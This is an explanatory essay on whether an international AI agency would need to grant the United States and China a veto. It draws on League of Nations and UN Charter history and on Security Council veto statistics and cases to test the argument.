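# Would an international AI agency have to give the United States and China a veto?

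## What would a veto in an AI agency be?

An international AI agency would be a body that governments create by treaty and give powers over the most advanced AI systems. No such agency existed at the end of November 2026. The United Nations has two young AI bodies: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which gathers evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where every country has a seat. Neither can order a government or a company to do anything. Some governments want more. At the General Assembly in September 2026, Germany and Singapore proposed mandatory testing and incident reporting, and Türkiye proposed a UN convention, according to *Look to the Skies* in the newsletter Regroup Playbook. More than 30 countries backed a declaration that called for, among other things, exploring whether the world needs a new AI institution.

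A veto in an AI agency would let one member stop a decision that would otherwise pass. The leading AI developers are mostly American or Chinese, and either government could refuse to join an agency in which the other members can outvote it. Giving both a veto is one way to reassure them. The UN Charter gave five states this power in 1945.

### What the agency might decide

Proposals differ in how much power they would give an agency. The table lists the main kinds of decision from least to most intrusive, followed by decisions about running the agency itself. "Compute" is the computing power a developer uses to train a model.

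| Decision | An example | If the agency decides nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standards | A common test of how capable a model is | Each country keeps its own tests |
| Compute limits | A cap on the compute for any one training run | No cap applies |
| Inspections | A visit to a data centre to check what is running there | The inspectors stay outside |
| Licences | Permission to train a model above a certain size | The developer has to wait |
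| Findings of violation | A ruling that a member let a company exceed the cap | The member's record stays clean |
| Orders to halt | An instruction to stop a training run | The run continues |
| Penalties | Suspension of a member's access to advanced chips | The member loses nothing |
| Budget | Money for inspectors and their equipment | Last year's budget continues, or spending stops, depending on the treaty |
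| Appointments | The choice of a director or chief inspector | The post stays empty, or the incumbent stays on |

A treaty binds only states that consent to it. An agency that the United States had not joined would therefore have no right to enter a data centre in Texas, and one that China had not joined could not halt a training run in Hangzhou. National governments already have this kind of power over companies on their own soil. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two models from the American developer Anthropic, which briefly had to withdraw them, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

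If only one of the two countries joined, a cap that held it back would also help the other catch up or pull ahead. Companies complain of the same problem on a smaller scale. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety work and later cited the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews, in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

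An agency without the United States and China would still have some power. It could publish standards, and some of its members might control supplies that both countries need. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips. But control over supplies would not let anyone see what American and Chinese developers do with the chips they already have.

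### The veto and other voting rules

Suppose an agency with 50 members votes on an order to halt a training run in China. Forty-nine members vote in favour and China votes against.

- Under **majority voting**, with one vote for each state, the order passes easily.
- Under **unanimity**, where every member must agree, the order fails. It would also fail if China were in favour and Luxembourg were the one objector, because unanimity gives every member a veto.
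- Under a **veto for two named states**, the United States and China, China's objection defeats the order. Luxembourg's would not.
- Under **weighted voting**, where some members have more votes than others, the result depends on China's share of the votes and on the majority that the treaty requires.

Under weighted voting, if a decision requires a fraction *q* of all the votes, a member with more than 1 − *q* can block it alone. A member with 16% of the votes can therefore block any decision that requires 85%, while a member with 40% cannot alone block one that requires a simple majority. Political scientists would call this kind of blocking power a de facto veto, because it comes from vote shares, money or custom rather than an express right. The United States has one at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, because it holds 16.5% of the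 votes and major decisions need 85% (GlobalCapital, *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division*).

A veto that comes from a member's share of the votes applies only to decisions that need a large majority. The IMF can approve loans by a simple majority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*, so the American share alone cannot block one. The veto also lasts only while the member's share is large enough. GlobalCapital cites reports that applying the formula from 2010 again would cut the American share by around 2.5 percentage points, leaving it below the 15% needed for a veto. If an AI agency allotted votes by, say, each member's share of the world's compute, a member could lose its veto in the same way, so a state that expected to fall behind might well prefer a veto written into the agency's rules.

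Pure veto rules for a few named states are rare. After the Second World War, about 45% of intergovernmental organisations used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted votes, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal literature review whose author claims no expertise in the field. These figures leave out much of the detail, since many organisations use different rules for different decisions.

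### Consensus, default outcomes and the decision to join

Many international bodies decide by consensus rather than by formal vote. Under positive consensus, a decision passes only if no member objects. This is slightly looser than unanimity, because a member that stays silent does not block the decision. If an AI agency needed positive consensus to adopt an inspector's finding that a state had broken the rules, the accused state could block the finding by objecting.

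Negative consensus reverses this, so a decision passes unless every member objects. The same finding would take effect unless all the members rejected it, including the state that brought the complaint. The accused state could still vote but could no longer block the finding.

The effect of a veto also depends on the default outcome, which is what happens if no decision is taken (the right-hand column of the table above). A veto can only keep that default in place. Suppose a Chinese company wants to train the largest model yet. If the treaty lets training go ahead unless the agency orders a halt, China can veto the order and the run continues. If the treaty forbids such training until the agency grants a licence, China's veto cannot help the company, and the United States can use its own veto to keep the run from ever starting. The two treaties could have identical voting clauses. The role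 of the default seems easy to overlook when people assume that a veto always favours inaction by the agency and freedom for the developer.

The last term, the participation condition, is the requirement that a state expect to do at least as well inside a body as outside it. China would meet it, for example, if it valued inspections of American laboratories more than it minded inspections of its own.

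In a simple model, let *B* be what a state gains from the restraint the agency imposes on others, *p* the chance that the other members outvote it on something vital, and *L* its loss if they do. The state joins if *B* is at least *p* × *L*. A veto reduces *p* to zero if it covers the matter in question. But it may also reduce *B*, because the state's rival has a veto too and can use it to escape the restraint that made membership attractive.

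### OpenAI's suggestion of May 2026

The idea of a body that includes both countries now has support outside academia. On 13 May 2026, hours before President Trump began talks with President Xi in Beijing, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, told reporters in Washington that the company would support a global AI governance body led by the United States, with China as a member. Claims Journal (2026) carried Bloomberg's report of the briefing in *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China*. Lehane compared the body to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear safety standards and includes China. He said one way to build it would be to link the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the US Commerce Department, with the AI safety institutes that other countries are setting up.

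Bloomberg's report contains no voting rule. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026) lists functions for the body that Bloomberg's report does not, such as safety benchmarks and sharing information about risks, but it gives no voting rule either. "Led by the US" could mean anything from a permanent US chair to a veto held only by the US, and the difference would presumably matter a lot to China.

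Comparisons with existing bodies don't settle the matter either. The IAEA decides most questions by majority and some, such as its budget, by two thirds, according to Forethought, and no state has a veto. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) cites an OpenAI official as saying that, at a lunch during the G7 summit, Canadian prime minister Mark Carney likened the proposed forum to the Financial Stability Board. That board, which coordinates financial regulators, works by consensus, and its decisions don't legally bind members.

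OpenAI's later statements differ on how much power an international body would have and which countries it would include. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, wrote in June that an international organisation should make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed" ("frontier" meaning the most capable models). The question of a veto would fully apply to a power like that. But after the G7 lunch Lehane spoke of a forum for "the different democratic countries", which would appear to leave China out. In September the company proposed technical standards that national governments could adopt or ignore, so no government would need a veto over them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, lists the ten countries whose safety institutes, alongside the American centre, would form the base of that work, and China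 is not one of them.

The United States and China have agreed to a smaller arrangement, with a bilateral dialogue and a direct channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). The alert channel makes no decisions that either government could veto.

### The argument for a veto

For an agency with real powers, the case for a veto runs as follows:

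1. The agency needs both the United States and China as members.
2. Neither state will join a body that can outvote it on vital matters.
3. Only a veto removes that risk.
4. Therefore the agency must grant both states a veto.

Whether premise 1 holds is largely a factual question about where the developers, chips and data centres are, and which of the powers in the table the agency is meant to have. The premise is strongest for compute limits and orders to halt, and weak for technical standards. Lehane's suggestion in May relied on something like it, as does a draft treaty that provides for a council of the United States and China.

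The evidence for premise 2 is what the two governments have said and which agreements they have signed. Their past memberships are better evidence than their statements, since a government that hopes for a veto has every reason to announce that it will not join without one. Forethought cites a study by Blake and Payton of some 300 organisations founded between 1944 and 2005, in which security bodies were more likely than others to require unanimity. That fits the premise, but the rules that founders accepted don't show which rules they would have refused. And most UN agencies decide by majority, and both countries belong to many of them, so the premise depends heavily on the word "vital".

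Premise 3 is weakest at the word "only", because one good alternative to a veto would refute it. The relevant evidence is therefore treaties that protected a powerful state by some other means. A state might accept an agency with narrow powers, or one that it could leave at short notice. It might also settle for an opt-out, which exempts it from a decision that still binds everyone else. These devices affect *L* or *p* without giving anyone the power to stop the agency. Weighted votes with a high threshold are a less clear case. If they amount to a de facto veto, they support the premise more than they refute it.

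Even if all three premises hold, the argument shows that a veto is necessary but not that it is sufficient. President Trump, whom VOA quotes in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", might reject an agency with a veto as readily as one without, and China, which has promoted its own World AI Cooperation Organization, might have other conditions. The argument also assumes that an agency either state can block is still worth having. The evidence on that point comes from bodies that already work this way, of which the UN Security Council has the longest record.

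## Why did the UN Charter give five states a veto?

The governments that planned the UN had the failure of the League of Nations in mind. The League began work in 1920 to prevent another world war. President Woodrow Wilson had done more than anyone to create it, but the US Senate rejected the peace treaty that contained its rules, and the United States never joined. In July 1945 the Senate approved the UN Charter, which gave the United States a veto, by 89 votes to 2. The United States would have had a blocking vote in the League too, so the veto does not by itself explain why the country joined the UN but not the League.

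### The American vote in the League

The League's founding treaty, the Covenant, set up an Assembly of all the members and a smaller Council. The main victors of the First World War, including the United States, were to have permanent seats on the Council. Under Article 5, decisions in either body required the agreement of every member at the meeting, unless the Covenant provided otherwise. Procedural matters needed only a majority. The State Department's Office of the Historian publishes the text with notes in *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*.

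Wilson made this point to senators at the White House on 19 August 1919, when he defended Article 10 of the League of Nations Covenant. In this article, the most disputed in the Covenant, members promised to "respect and preserve as against external aggression" one another's territory and independence. According to the transcript, the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Treaty of Peace with Germany* (1919), Wilson argued that the League's Council could only advise on how to keep this promise, and that each government was free to reject the advice. He said the Council could not even give advice without an American vote in favour, except when the United States was itself a party to the matter, and then "the trouble is hers anyhow".

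Article 15 set out the exception for parties. It applied to serious disputes between members that they had not taken to arbitration or a court:

1. The Council tried to settle the dispute. If it failed, it published a report with recommendations.
2. The parties' votes did not count towards unanimity on the report.
3. If all the other Council members agreed to the report, no League member could go to war with a party that followed its recommendations. If they did not all agree, each member could take whatever action it thought necessary.

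Either party could also move the dispute to the Assembly. A report there needed the agreement of every Council member and a majority of the other members, again not counting the parties to the dispute.

So in a dispute with Britain, the United States could not have blocked a report against its own position. The report would not have forced the United States to do anything, but if Britain had accepted the recommendations and the United States had gone to war anyway, Article 16 would have required every other member to cut off trade with it.

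The League used the exception against Japan in February 1933, when the Assembly found against it for seizing Manchuria. Japan cast the only vote against the resolution, and the vote did not count. A month later Japan gave notice that it was leaving. The rule worked as its drafters intended and the League lost a great power, though Japan might well have left over any serious attempt to restrain it.

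### Why the Senate still refused

Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, wanted to approve the treaty only with reservations, which are statements limiting what a state accepts. Approval needed two thirds of the senators voting. *The Treaty of Peace with Germany in the United States Senate* (Finch, 1920) gives the results of the Senate's three votes.

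| Date | Terms | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 1919 | With reservations | 39 | 55 |
| 19 November 1919 | Without reservations | 38 | 53 |
| 19 March 1920 | With reservations | 49 | 35 |

In March a switch of seven votes would have been enough.

The Congressional Record (1920) prints the fifteen reservations attached to the treaty in March. Under the second, the United States assumed no obligation under Article 10 to defend any other country, with troops or economic measures, unless Congress decided to do so in the particular case. A veto in the Council could not have achieved this, because the promise in Article 10 would have applied from the day the United States joined, whether or not the Council ever met. If the American delegate had vetoed the Council's advice, the promise would still have stood, and the members would have had to work out for themselves how to keep it.

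An AI treaty could raise the same difficulty. If the treaty itself capped compute, the cap would bind the United States as soon as it joined, and a veto over the agency's later decisions would not lift the cap.

Senators also cared about which Americans would control the vote. The delegate on the Council would presumably have taken instructions from the president, but the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. Senator Wesley Jones proposed barring the delegate from consenting to anything that might involve American forces until Congress authorized it. The Senate rejected this by 34 to 50, as Voteview's *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 115* records, but the reservation on Article 10 still left the final decision with Congress.

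Another complaint was that the British Empire had six votes in the Assembly, because Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa and India were members as well as Britain. This mattered little on ordinary questions, where one American vote could block all six, but it mattered more in a dispute with Britain, where the American vote would not count and Canada's might. An amendment to give the United States as many votes as any empire failed by 38 to 40 in October 1919, according to Voteview's *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 54*. By March 1920 the Senate had settled on a reservation that the United States would not be bound by a finding in such a dispute if any part of the other side's empire had voted.

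The treaty finally failed because people who mostly wanted to join the League disagreed over its terms. Senator Robert Owen, a Democrat who supported the League, told the Senate that more than 80 of its 96 members would accept the treaty with some set of reservations. He compared Lodge's text on Article 10 with the Democrats' own and found no real difference. But Wilson thought practically all the reservations nullified the treaty, and Democrats cast 23 of the 35 votes against it in March.

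The reservations are also evidence about premise 3 of the argument for a veto, that nothing except a veto would remove the risk of membership. They were opt-outs, and 49 senators voted to join the League on those terms. Other members might have agreed to them. *The Charter of the United Nations and the Lodge Reservations* (1947), an article in an American law journal, notes that Lord Grey, a former British foreign secretary, publicly urged the Allies to accept them.

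### From Dumbarton Oaks to Yalta

The American government wanted the veto from the start, though people often associate it with Stalin. Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, recalled in his memoirs telling a group of senators in the spring of 1944 that the veto was in the American plan mainly on account of the United States. Arthur Vandenberg, a leading Republican on foreign policy who was in the group, wrote in his diary that May that he was surprised to find Hull guarding "our American veto" so carefully.

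American, British and Soviet officials met at Dumbarton Oaks, a mansion in Washington, in August 1944, and Chinese officials replaced the Soviet ones for the last part of the talks. They agreed on a Security Council that could order sanctions and military action, with permanent seats for the great powers, and accepted that such decisions would need the agreement of all the permanent members. They disagreed about whether a permanent member should vote on a dispute to which it was a party. The British and Americans thought it should not, much as in Article 15 of the Covenant. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet ambassador, insisted on a veto with no exceptions. The proposals published in October left the voting rule blank.

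The Soviet Union had its own reason to dislike the League's rule. In December 1939 the League Council expelled it for attacking Finland, under a provision that did not count the accused state's vote. At Yalta in February 1945, Stalin told Roosevelt and Churchill that his colleagues in Moscow could not forget the expulsion.

The Americans offered a compromise at Yalta. A memorandum of 6 February, reproduced in *Malta & Crimea Conferences (ARGONAUT)* (1945), gives the formula for a Council of eleven:

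- Each member has one vote.
- Procedural decisions need any seven votes.
- All other decisions need seven votes, including those of all the permanent members.
- A party to a dispute abstains while the Council is trying to settle it peacefully, even if the party is a permanent member.

Stalin accepted the next day. A permanent member could no longer block a recommendation on how to settle its own dispute, but it could block sanctions or force against itself. It could also veto a recommendation in a dispute between two other states. Smaller members lost the individual veto they had held in the League Council.

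### The objections at San Francisco

The conference that drew up the Charter opened in San Francisco on 25 April 1945, and fifty states took part. The smaller ones had little hope of removing the veto and mostly tried to narrow it. Herbert Evatt, Australia's minister for external affairs, was their best-known spokesman. Australia wanted to confine the veto to enforcement and keep it out of the peaceful settlement of disputes, according to a cable of 24 May from its Department of External Affairs (1945). It also wanted to stop any single great power from blocking amendments to the Charter.

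Debate on the voting formula began in committee on 17 May. Nobody seemed sure what the formula covered, so on 22 May the smaller states gave the four sponsoring governments (the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China) a list of questions about it. Forde and Evatt told Australia's acting prime minister, Ben Chifley, that the press expected only a general reply (*Forde and Evatt to Chifley*, 1945).

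The sponsors did not agree on the answers either. According to a report by Forde and Evatt on 4 June, the Soviet ambassador had told the other sponsors on 1 June that his government interpreted the veto as covering even the discussion of a dispute. The American delegation rejected this, and for several days it was unclear whether the conference could finish its work. Harry Hopkins, President Truman's envoy in Moscow, took the question to Stalin, who gave way on 6 June.

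The sponsors issued a joint statement the next day. New Zealand newspapers carried its text, as Papers Past's *Voting Procedure* shows, and the United Nations later reprinted it in a study of how the Council votes. It confirmed that no member alone could prevent discussion, and laid down how to decide whether a question was procedural, which became a source of trouble later. The rest was mostly a defence of the veto:

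- The great powers were not claiming a new right, because permanent members of the League Council had always had one.
- The great powers could not act alone, since they needed at least two other votes. Five non-permanent members could block a decision between them.
- An early step such as an investigation might begin a chain of events that ended in enforcement, so the veto had to cover early steps too.
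- Permanent members would carry most of the burden of keeping the peace, and no one could expect them to act on decisions that they had opposed.

The sponsors said there could be no organisation without the formula. Senator Tom Connally, the Democratic chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee and a member of the American delegation, was blunter. By his own account, he told the smaller states that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but would also have to report that they had torn up the Charter, and he then tore up a copy in front of them.

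The Australian amendment would have removed the veto over conciliation but kept it for enforcement. It failed on 13 June, with 10 votes for, 20 against, 15 abstentions and 5 states absent. Evatt (1945), in *Evatt to Chifley*, took the result as "remarkable evidence of general approval" for his position. New Zealand, the Netherlands, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Cuba were among those that voted with Australia, and he counted Belgium, Canada and India among the states that had supported its general view but abstained. Evatt had an interest in making the defeat look good, but only 20 of the 50 states did vote for the great powers' position.

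Some states probably abstained because they believed Connally. Latin American delegates denied this the following year. They resented the charge that they had let the voting article through under "pressure", according to a New Zealand report in the National Library of New Zealand. Evatt objected strongly to a rule that let one nation stop the Council from conciliating, but he was not prepared to wreck the conference and assured Chifley that Australia would work to preserve the Charter "to the end".

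### The Senate's approval

The conference approved the Charter unanimously on 25 June. According to a chronology reposted by Statehood Hawaii (2020), Vandenberg that day called it the world's only hope of maintaining collective security and promised to seek ratification "with reasonable speed". The US Senate approved it on 28 July.

The veto clearly helped the Charter win Senate approval. One speaker in the debate of 23 July, quoted in *The Charter of the United Nations and the Lodge Reservations*, assured senators that no one could call the United States into sanctions "without our own free and untrammeled consent". But the speaker also cited other safeguards. The country could leave the UN when it liked and need not accept the World Court's jurisdiction, and the UN would have no say over American domestic questions. The article concludes that Roosevelt's administration had kept out of the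 Charter everything important that the Senate majority had objected to in 1920. It also gives much of the credit to Roosevelt's early decision to keep the issue out of party politics.

So the vote of 89 to 2 does not show what the veto achieved by itself. The veto was far more useful than the American vote in the League would have been, because the Charter contains no promise like Article 10 to defend every other member. Members must join in sanctions or military action only when the Security Council decides on it, so a veto over those decisions covered most of what the Senate had feared in 1920.

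### The veto as the price of entry

On one reading, the other states accepted the veto so that the United States and the Soviet Union would join. Hull, Connally and Gromyko all treated the veto as a condition of joining, and the American threat to stay out was credible because 33 of the 96 senators could have blocked the Charter.

But the Soviet Union joined the UN with a weaker veto than it had first demanded. It insisted on a veto with no exceptions in 1944, accepted one exception at Yalta, and gave up its claim to block discussion in June 1945. Nobody knows how much more it or the United States would have conceded, because the Australian amendment failed and neither had to choose between accepting a narrower veto and staying out.

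The reading also fits some of the five states better than others. The UN could probably have started without France, which took no part in the talks at Dumbarton Oaks or Yalta, or without China, which was weak and depended on American aid.

If this reading is right, the case for a veto in an AI agency depends on the terms on which the American and Chinese governments would refuse to join. Other members should expect both governments to ask at first for more than they need to join. The other members could offer each government a veto over the few decisions it fears most, or an opt-out like Lodge's reservations, and see whether that is enough. They should also look at the duties in the treaty itself, because a government might stay out over those even if it could veto everything else.

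### The veto as a guard against war

The other reading is that the veto keeps the organisation, once it exists, from going to war with a great power. According to the New Zealand report's summary, Connally told the General Assembly in 1946 that a Council decision against the determined opposition of permanent members "would mean war, not peace". If seven members of the Council had been able to order military action against the Soviet Union, the other members would have had to fight a great power or ignore an order that they had promised to obey. By preventing such an order, the veto protects small states as well as large ones. This would be a reason to have a veto even if every great power had been willing to join without one. An opt-out would not give the same protection, because the Council could still order action against the state that held it.

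A majority might refuse to vote for action that would start a world war, so the veto guards only against a reckless or mistaken majority. The argument also supports a veto over sanctions and force, which Australia accepted, but not obviously one over conciliation or amendments, which the Charter's veto also covers. The sponsors tried to close this gap by arguing that even an investigation could start a chain of events that ended in force. But that argument seems to justify a veto over discussion too, since discussion can start the chain just as easily, and the sponsors had agreed that no one could veto discussion. Evatt replied that blocking conciliation makes force more likely, because it removes the best chance to settle a dispute early.

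For AI, this reading supports a veto only over decisions that could lead to a serious confrontation with the United States or China. One example might be an order to halt a training run in China, backed by cutting off the country's supply of chips. A shared test of models' capabilities would not qualify, nor would the agency's budget. Even for an order to halt, a veto would only keep the agency out of the confrontation. If China vetoed the order and the United States believed the run was dangerous, the United States might still act alone.

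## How often has the Security Council veto been used, and what did it block?

By the end of November 2026, the five permanent members had cast at least 323 vetoes in the Security Council, blocking 267 draft resolutions and amendments. Over the same eighty years, the Council adopted more than 2,800 resolutions. These totals are a poor guide to how much the veto mattered. Many vetoes only delayed a country's entry into the UN, and the totals leave out drafts that never came to a vote because a veto was threatened.

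A permanent member's "no" counts as a veto only if the proposal has enough other votes to pass. The threshold was seven votes until 1965 and has been nine since the Council grew from eleven members to fifteen. A permanent member's abstention does not block a proposal.

### The totals

The table follows the running count in SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025) and adds the vetoes from 2026. SCProcedure is the companion website to a standard handbook on the Council.

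| Period | Soviet Union / Russia | United States | United Kingdom | France | China | Proposals blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–69 | 103 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 109 |
| 1970–89 | 11 | 67 | 27 | 14 | 2 | 84 |
| 1990–99 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 2000–09 | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| 2010–19 | 19 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 22 |
| 2020–Nov 2026 | 19 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 28 |
| Total | 158 | 94 | 30 | 18 | 23 | 267 |

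The government in Taiwan held China's seat until 1971 and cast one of the 23 Chinese vetoes. Two private votes on the choice of Secretary-General, in 1953 and 1996, appear only in the last column because the official records do not show which state cast the veto.

Published counts differ for several reasons:

- When several permanent members veto the same draft, some counts record several vetoes and others record one blocked draft. On 30 April 1981 the United States, Britain and France together vetoed four drafts on Namibia, which makes twelve vetoes.
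- The UN's own list, the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council*, omits three recent vetoes of amendments, one on Gaza in 2023 and two on Ukraine in 2025.
- The Library's list also omits a batch of votes on new members from 13 December 1955. This probably explains why Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) counts 37 Soviet vetoes of membership applications, while Sievers and Daws, in *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace*, count 51.
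- Global Policy Forum's *Changing Patterns in the Use of the Veto in the Security Council* mentions 43 more vetoes, cast behind closed doors against candidates for Secretary-General, and keeps them out of its table.

Security Council Report, a research group that follows the Council, and SCProcedure's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) both count 320 vetoes, but only by coincidence. The first count stops at the end of 2025 and includes the two private votes, while the second continues to April 2026 and excludes them.

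### The main phases

About half of the Soviet vetoes before 1970 blocked applications to join the UN. According to Sievers and Daws, the Soviet Union was responding to what it saw as a Western effort to keep out the socialist states of Eastern Europe. The Western states could keep them out without a veto, because together they could hold an application below the seven votes it needed. The Soviet Union vetoed Italy's application five times between 1947 and 1952. In December 1955 the two sides agreed to admit sixteen countries, including Italy and four communist states.

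The United States cast no veto until 17 March 1970, presumably because drafts it opposed rarely had enough votes to pass anyway. That changed as former colonies joined the UN. Since 1970 it has cast more vetoes than any other permanent member, most often to protect Israel. In the 1970s and 1980s it also joined Britain and France in vetoing measures against South Africa, with which all three had strong economic ties. On 31 October 1977 the three vetoed three drafts on South Africa, but four days later the Council imposed a mandatory arms embargo on the country.

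Vetoes almost stopped when the Cold War ended. Moscow cast none between February 1984 and May 1993. Britain and France cast their last on 23 December 1989, when they and the United States blocked a draft resolution condemning the American invasion of Panama. In the 1990s vetoes defeated ten proposals, fewer than in any other decade.

Vetoes became common again after civil war began in Syria in 2011. Russia has vetoed 18 drafts on Syria, ten of them with China, and four drafts on Ukraine since 2014. The United States vetoed six drafts on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict between October 2023 and September 2025. The last three each had 14 votes in favour, and only the United States voted against. Russia and China vetoed two American drafts on the same conflict. According to Security Council Report, vetoes defeated seven drafts in 2024, the most in any year since 1986.

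### The panel of experts on Iran

In September 2026 the United States proposed that a panel of UN experts keep monitoring the sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme. The panel's job was to report violations to the Council committee in charge of the sanctions. On 17 September eleven members voted for the draft and two abstained, but Russia and China vetoed it (Massoud 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*).

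The sanctions had returned a year earlier through a procedure that the negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal had designed to get around the veto. If a party to the deal complained that Iran was in breach, the old sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to ensure that the sanctions returned, but not to stop them.

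This "snapback" reversed the default outcome for the sanctions but not for the panel monitoring them, which needed a new mandate that Russia and China could block. Both countries maintain that the Council's resolution endorsing the deal expired on 18 October 2025 and that no sanctions remain to be monitored, according to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador, told the General Assembly on 1 October that the United States would form its own panel and invite other countries to join, but he did not say how the panel would work.

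In March 2024, Russia similarly vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Thirteen members voted for renewal and China abstained. Later that year, the United States and ten other countries set up a monitoring team outside the UN. Such teams can collect much of the same evidence, but governments that distrust Washington will find their reports easier to dismiss. An AI agency could have the same weakness if its treaty set permanent compute limits but left the inspectors dependent on a yearly vote.

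### The mission in Western Sahara

Morocco annexed Western Sahara, a former Spanish colony, in 1975. The Polisario Front, which represents the Sahrawi people, wants a vote on independence. In 1991 the UN sent a mission to monitor a ceasefire and help prepare a referendum, which has never taken place.

The mission's mandate was due to expire on 31 October 2026. An American draft would have kept the mission going past that date and affirmed "genuine autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty" as the only feasible basis for a settlement. Accounts differ on how long the mission would have continued. Lederer (2026), in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, reported that it would have closed on 30 April 2027 and that a political mission would have replaced it. According to Le Site Info's *Sahara marocain* (2026), Waltz later told the General Assembly that the draft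 would have extended the mission for a year.

On 30 October the draft won 11 votes, with three abstentions, and Russia vetoed it. The Council then voted on a Russian draft that would only have extended the mission for a year. It got three votes, with the United States against and 11 members abstaining. Arab News called both votes vetoes in its headline, *Russia, US veto rival UN Western Sahara resolutions*, but the US vote was not a veto, because the Russian draft was six votes short of passing anyway.

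With no new mandate, a small UN team began winding the mission down on 1 November, according to local reports cited in The Rio Times' *Russia Faces UN Assembly Over Sahara Veto*. The European Union's ambassador complained that the withdrawal was hasty and lacked a proper transition. Morocco, whose plan Russia had just blocked, welcomed the end of the mission as a step towards removing the dispute from the UN's agenda.

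Russia had wanted the mission to continue, but its veto contributed to the closure because the mandate would expire unless the Council renewed it. The Council could still have kept the mission open by passing the Russian draft, but 11 members abstained. Some of them may have seen little point in supporting a text that the United States could have vetoed.

### The hidden veto

If members expect a veto, they may weaken a draft resolution or never put it to a vote. Diplomats call this the hidden or pocket veto, and no official count includes it. Security Council Report lists Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan among the places where open or implied veto threats prevented meaningful action against atrocities. In 1999 NATO intervened in Kosovo without asking the Council for authority, because its members feared a Russian veto and possibly a Chinese one. The Rwandan and Kosovo cases both date from the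 1990s, a decade that looks quiet if only formal vetoes are counted.

Veto counts leave out proposals that were dropped because a permanent member threatened to block them. A low count can therefore mean either that the permanent members agreed or that everyone knew what they would block. These threats leave little written evidence because members usually circulate a draft as a Council document only when they think it has a reasonable chance of passing. Diplomats recall open threats, but implied threats are harder to establish because the government concerned can deny making them.

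Aid to Syria is a rare case in which the veto visibly weakened the resolutions that passed. In 2019 the Council authorised UN convoys to enter through four border crossings without the Syrian government's consent. Russia and China vetoed a renewal in December, and in January 2020 the Council kept two crossings. They vetoed two more drafts that July, and the Council then kept one. Counting the three vetoes and two renewals would not show that the number of crossings fell from four to one.

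Counts of vetoes can also overstate their effect, because some sponsors put a draft to the vote knowing it will fail. Russia has told the General Assembly that vetoes often result from tactical manoeuvres meant to make an opponent look bad. Russia has an obvious interest in saying so, but all the permanent members know how to embarrass one another this way. The hidden veto probably still matters more than these staged defeats, because a draft that its sponsors never expected to pass does the Council little harm when it fails.

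### Did the veto cause the deadlock?

The Security Council adopted 646 resolutions between 1946 and 1989, or about 15 a year, and 638 in the 1990s, or about 64 a year. The veto rule was the same in both periods, so the rule alone cannot explain the increase. The obvious explanation is that Moscow and Washington had stopped treating most conflicts as part of a contest with each other. Security Council Report writes of "the gridlock caused by the veto", which is the usual view among the UN's smaller members, but the Council's output makes this look too simple.

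The Council has passed fewer resolutions since then, with 54 in 2022, 50 in 2023 and 46 in 2024. About two thirds of these were unanimous, compared with more than nine tenths in the 2000s. Even in these more divided years, the Council passed several resolutions for each one that a veto defeated.

These figures are less reassuring than they look, because many resolutions only renew an existing mission or sanctions committee. The veto also accounts for some of the unanimity, since members drop or weaken contested drafts before the vote.

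The strongest evidence against the veto is that every vetoed draft had enough support to pass. When 14 members vote for a ceasefire resolution and one votes against, it is odd to say the Council is deadlocked by its own divisions. Some members might have voted differently if they had known the decision would take effect, but surely not all of them. Rivalry between the permanent members seems to explain why vetoes become more or less frequent, but a single permanent member can block a draft only because the veto rule allows it.

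### What a majority could have done

On 25 February 2022, the day after launching its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia vetoed a draft Security Council resolution that deplored its aggression. Eleven members voted in favour, and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained. If the resolution had passed, Russia would almost certainly have kept fighting, as it did when the General Assembly deplored the invasion a week later. A majority of the Council would not have sent troops against a nuclear power either, which suggests that the Council could not have stopped Russia even without the veto.

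Economic sanctions are a harder case. Unlike the Assembly, the Council can oblige every UN member to cut off trade. China and India would probably have ignored such an order, but some smaller countries that declined to join Western sanctions might have obeyed it.

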